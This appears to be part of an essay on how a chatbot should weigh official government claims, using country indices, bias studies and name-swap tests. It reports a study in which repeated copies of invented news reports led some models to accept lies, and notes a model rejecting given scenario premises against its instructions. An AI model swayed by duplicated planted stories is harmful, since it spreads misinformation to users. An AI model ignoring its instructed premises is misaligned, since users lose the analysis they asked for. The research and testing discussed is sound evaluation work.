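The answer begins with a conclusion and gives the official figure with the reason for doubting it. It uses the registers as evidence against the government's count, which a chatbot that distrusted all official sources could not do. It also includes the government's objection, which was partly fair. A reader who thinks the chatbot favours the WHO too much can see what the conclusion depends on.

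The same criteria support a more trusting answer about American jobs: "The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate is that employers cut about 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though later reports may change that figure by tens of thousands." Two of the criteria count against trusting the figure, because the president has an obvious interest in it and can dismiss the bureau's head. The yearly comparison with employers' tax records outweighs them for now. If the administration stopped publishing that comparison, the chatbot should become more doubtful without waiting for a new democracy score.

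### What country indices measure

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) scores press freedom from 0 to 100. It combines a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets with a questionnaire for specialists. Five indicators cover political, economic, legal, social and security conditions. RSF (2026) put over half of the world's countries in its two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious".

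In 2023 RSF ranked India 161st for press freedom and Afghanistan, under the Taliban, 152nd. An RSF representative explained in Newslaundry's *Press freedom index* (2023) that the ranking is based on the situation in a country, not its political system. That is reasonable to measure, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to whether officials tell the truth. A chatbot that used the ranking to decide how far to trust official figures would give the Taliban's more weight than India's.

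Étienne de Floirac, in Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), argues that RSF judges every country by the Western idea of the press as an opponent of the state. He also questions why Qatar is 75th, not far below the United States at 64th, when RSF itself acknowledges that Qatari media often follow the official line. He finds the very low rank of the United Arab Emirates hard to understand, because the country appears to hold no professional journalists in prison. This point is weaker than the one about Qatar, because a government may not need to imprison journalists who are afraid to offend it.

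Freedom House (2026) asks 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties in each country and awards up to four points for each. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts proposed scores, then defended them before staff and a panel of 28 advisers until they reached a consensus. Freedom House concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

Freedom House gets over 90% of its income from the American government, so it is not an independent source on that government's record, even if no government money goes into its annual report on freedom. According to its *Financial Statements* (2026), $64.1 million of its $69.3 million in revenue for the year to June 2025 came from American federal grants. Freedom House says that private donors pay for the whole report, which is plausible, since companies, foundations and individuals gave about $4.1 million and the organisation spent about $4.0 million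 on research and publications.

A bigger problem for judging claims about war is that a government's acts abroad don't lower its own score. Freedom House's *FAQ* explains that if a state carries out air strikes in another country, the effects count mainly in the score of the country it hits. A chatbot that used this index to decide how much to discount governments' claims would therefore treat the coalition's figures for civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria as claims by free countries, and would direct most of its doubt at officials in the places the coalition bombed.

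V-Dem typically asks five experts to rate each feature of a country's political system. A statistical model then adjusts for differences in how reliable the experts are and how strictly they use the scale. V-Dem also publishes uncertainty ranges with its scores. The United States scored 0.57 for liberal democracy in 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below its 2024 score of 0.75.

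The fall in V-Dem's score for the United States mainly reflects weaker limits on the president, a weaker rule of law and less freedom of expression. Those are good reasons to watch the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but they don't show that its figures have become less accurate. The latest check against tax records found a smaller error than the previous check did. A chatbot that based its trust on V-Dem's score would still have cut the weight it gives the bureau's figures by about a quarter.

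Political scientists also disagree about whether experts' ratings have drifted. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) looked at indicators that need no expert judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections. Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Leaders might also have turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Others replied that the answer depends heavily on how researchers define democracy.

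Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for such pessimism in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy and didn't find it, though they acknowledge that they didn't test for it directly. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* describes a single puzzling case, in which V-Dem recorded a decline in Ukraine while the country had fairly free elections, varied media and no arrests of opposition leaders. Outsiders can only guess why V-Dem recorded that decline.

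A chatbot that relied on memory for the scores would add its own errors. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that models reproduce V-Dem's expert ratings very well overall. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated the test with newer models across 53 indicators and 171 countries, and found that every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. Remembered scores are therefore least reliable just after a government has changed its behaviour, when users most need them to be right.

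### Objections to judging each claim

Prejudice can go unnoticed in the ratings for the five criteria, because someone has to judge matters such as how independent a prison inspectorate is. Small biases also compound. Suppose a developer multiplies the five ratings to get a weight, and lowers each one by 20% for a country it dislikes. The weight falls by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although no single rating looks outrageous.

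Written criteria at least make it possible to find the slant. A developer can publish its ratings, report how the answer changes across the range of reasonable ratings, and have people rate descriptions with the country's name removed. Removing the name won't help with famous cases such as al-Ahli, which anyone who follows the news would recognise. But a chatbot that judges governments without stated criteria has the same biases and gives outsiders less to examine.

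Governments can also make their accounts look independently confirmed by appointing an inspectorate that always clears the police, or by planting the same story on several news sites. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how well the second trick works on language models that judge whether claims are true. Researchers gave the models reports from invented outlets that contained lies about invented people.

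| Model | Accepted the lie after one report | Accepted it after three identical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% |

Both models ignored a note explaining that the copies came from one source. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished identical reports from differently worded ones and used information about their sources. Better models may therefore overcome this weakness, although a government can reword its copies.

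The best protection against being misled is to give most credit to evidence that is hard to fake. A government can easily write "independent" into a law. It is much harder to keep publishing embarrassing figures or to let foreign investigators choose which detention cells to visit. Falsifying records that thousands of employers also hold is difficult too. Argentina's statistics institute kept its name and offices after the government took it over, so a chatbot that looked only at the institute's formal status would have missed the change.

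Elected governments may argue that they deserve more trust than dictatorships, because voters, opposition parties and reporters can punish them for lying. On average they are probably right, but most of that advantage should already show up in the criteria. In the earlier example, country A could be a democracy and country B an autocracy. In both, figures open to auditors would be accurate 90% of the time and the others 40% of the time.

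| | Share open to auditors | Accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Country A (democracy) | 80% | 80% |
| Country B (autocracy) | 20% | 50% |

Someone who knows only the type of government should trust a democracy's figures more. Once they also know whether auditors could check a particular figure, the type of government adds no further information, and giving the figure extra credit for coming from a democracy would count the same advantage twice.

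If a chatbot has no information about the office that produced a figure, however, the type of government is useful evidence. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%, which is a reason to start with more doubt about an autocracy's figure. A strictly neutral rule ignores that evidence. The loss is small when the chatbot can look up how the office works and larger when it can't. A developer could reasonably accept it so that honest offices in unfree countries can earn full trust.

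An elected government has authority that a dictator lacks, such as the right to set taxes or sign treaties in its people's name, but that does not make its count of the people its police have killed more reliable.

A ministry could also object that no one gave an AI company the standing to judge states. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that taking some kind of position is unavoidable on every political topic, and that arguments about neutral states also apply to private developers. A chatbot helps somebody whether it repeats the official figure, attributes it or refuses to discuss it. Newspapers and encyclopedias also judge official claims without asking permission, and no one has to accept their judgements.

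AI companies have a conflict of interest, which is a more serious worry than their standing. They sell services to governments and need permission to operate in many countries. A company can't remove that conflict by promising to be fair, but it can publish its criteria, have its chatbot give reasons, and let outsiders test and contest the answers, much as the International Court of Justice publishes its reasoning for anyone to dispute.

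A chatbot's mistakes do more harm when more people rely on it. If ten newspapers each independently have a one in ten chance of getting a story wrong, the chance that most of them get it wrong is about one in 7,000. If all their readers switch to one chatbot with the same error rate, the chance that most readers get the wrong story is one in ten. Newspapers often copy each other, as they did on the night of the al-Ahli explosion, so the real difference is smaller, but it is still a reason to want several chatbots that don't share a rule or a search index.

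*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* takes nearly the opposite view, that one information source everyone trusts is better than several that hostile groups trust separately. Shared trust would help people argue from common facts, but it would also make each error more harmful. Every rule of deference has this problem. If the rule is to accept official accounts, the government's errors reach everybody. An answer that gives a range and its reasons does less damage when it is wrong, because some readers will notice the weak step in the reasoning.

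### Swapping the country's name

Researchers can test whether a chatbot treats like evidence alike by holding the evidence fixed and changing the country's name:

1. Write an official claim about an invented event, with a description of who made it, what they stood to gain, who could check it, and how accurate the same office has been before.
2. Ask the chatbot whether the claim is true, using the names of several real countries, an invented country and no country at all.
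3. Record how often it accepts the claim under each name.
4. Repeat the test with stronger and weaker evidence.

The effect of the name is then:

name effect = share accepted under country A's name − share accepted under country B's name

Suppose the results look like this:

| | Norway | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 90% | 70% |
| Weak evidence | 30% | 10% |

The evidence rightly changes the acceptance rate by 60 points, but the government's name also changes it by 20 when it should have no effect. Both measurements matter because a chatbot that accepted or rejected every official claim would have a name effect of zero.

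The description has to include the office's track record. Otherwise the country's name is evidence of that record, and a chatbot that takes the name into account may be reasoning well. The test also needs many questions. With a different set of 400 questions for each country and acceptance rates near 50%, chance can easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between two countries. Asking the same questions about each country reduces this chance variation.

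*Whose Facts Win?* records the probability a model gives to each answer, and testers could get a finer measurement by doing the same. They could put real country names in its tables and compare a "Civil Registry of Norway" with a "Civil Registry of Turkey".

Several studies have swapped or removed country labels, but none measured whether models accept a government's claims about its own record. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, then showed them the same statements with descriptions of different authors attached. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations.

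In one case, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" but 0% when the author was "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. This suggests that the label led DeepSeek to judge whether the argument was proper for that speaker instead of whether it was good. The study concerned private individuals, so a label such as "China's foreign ministry" might have a different effect.

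*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) collected opposing national accounts of 109 historical events and asked four models which account was correct. On the 14 events that involved the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account in 81% of answers, without being told which country each account came from. The researchers then labelled each account with its country, and in a final test swapped the labels.

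| Model | Rejected both accounts, no labels | Rejected both accounts, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0% | 14% |

The rise is weak evidence of bias, because swapping the names in a real dispute produces false history, and a model that has learned the real history is right to object. The researchers also didn't establish which account of each of those 14 events was more accurate, so the preference for the American account may reflect the facts. Testing models on invented events avoids both problems.

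Choi and colleagues ran a test with a similar difficulty. They took resolutions that the UN Security Council had adopted, told four models that one of the five permanent members had vetoed each one, and asked which member had most likely done so. The models named Russia far more often than the other members. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because no member had vetoed these resolutions. But Russia has used its veto often in recent years, so it is a sensible guess when the question gives no other evidence. The unequal results therefore can't show that the models treated similar evidence differently.

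*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest of these designs. In each of its 61 scenarios, one country's forces commit an international crime against another country. The scenarios are set in the future so that they couldn't match a real event. Seven models that anyone can download answered each question twice, with the attacker and the victim swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15, based on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

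Two long answers always differ somewhat, and without a baseline this ordinary inconsistency would look like political bias. Abboud and colleagues therefore also tested invented countries and calm pairs such as France and Germany as controls. Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. As a second baseline, Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening sentence without changing the countries. Swapping the names changed the answers more than rewording did, by 1.24 points for the countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls.

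Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario. In 22% of the country pairs in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, rejected the premise for only one country. Leaving out refusals and rejected premises cut its score by about a third. A model may judge it implausible that a particular country would commit the crime, but its instructions were to take the facts as given.

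Hiding the countries' names from the judge hardly changed the scores, so the judge's opinions of those countries probably don't explain the result. The tests were all in English and left out the commercial chatbots that most people use. The researchers also told the models what had happened, whereas a user who asks about a death in custody wants to know whom to believe. Abboud and colleagues' method would fit that question if researchers replaced the attacks with ministries' denials, kept the autopsy and witness accounts the same, and changed only the country's name.
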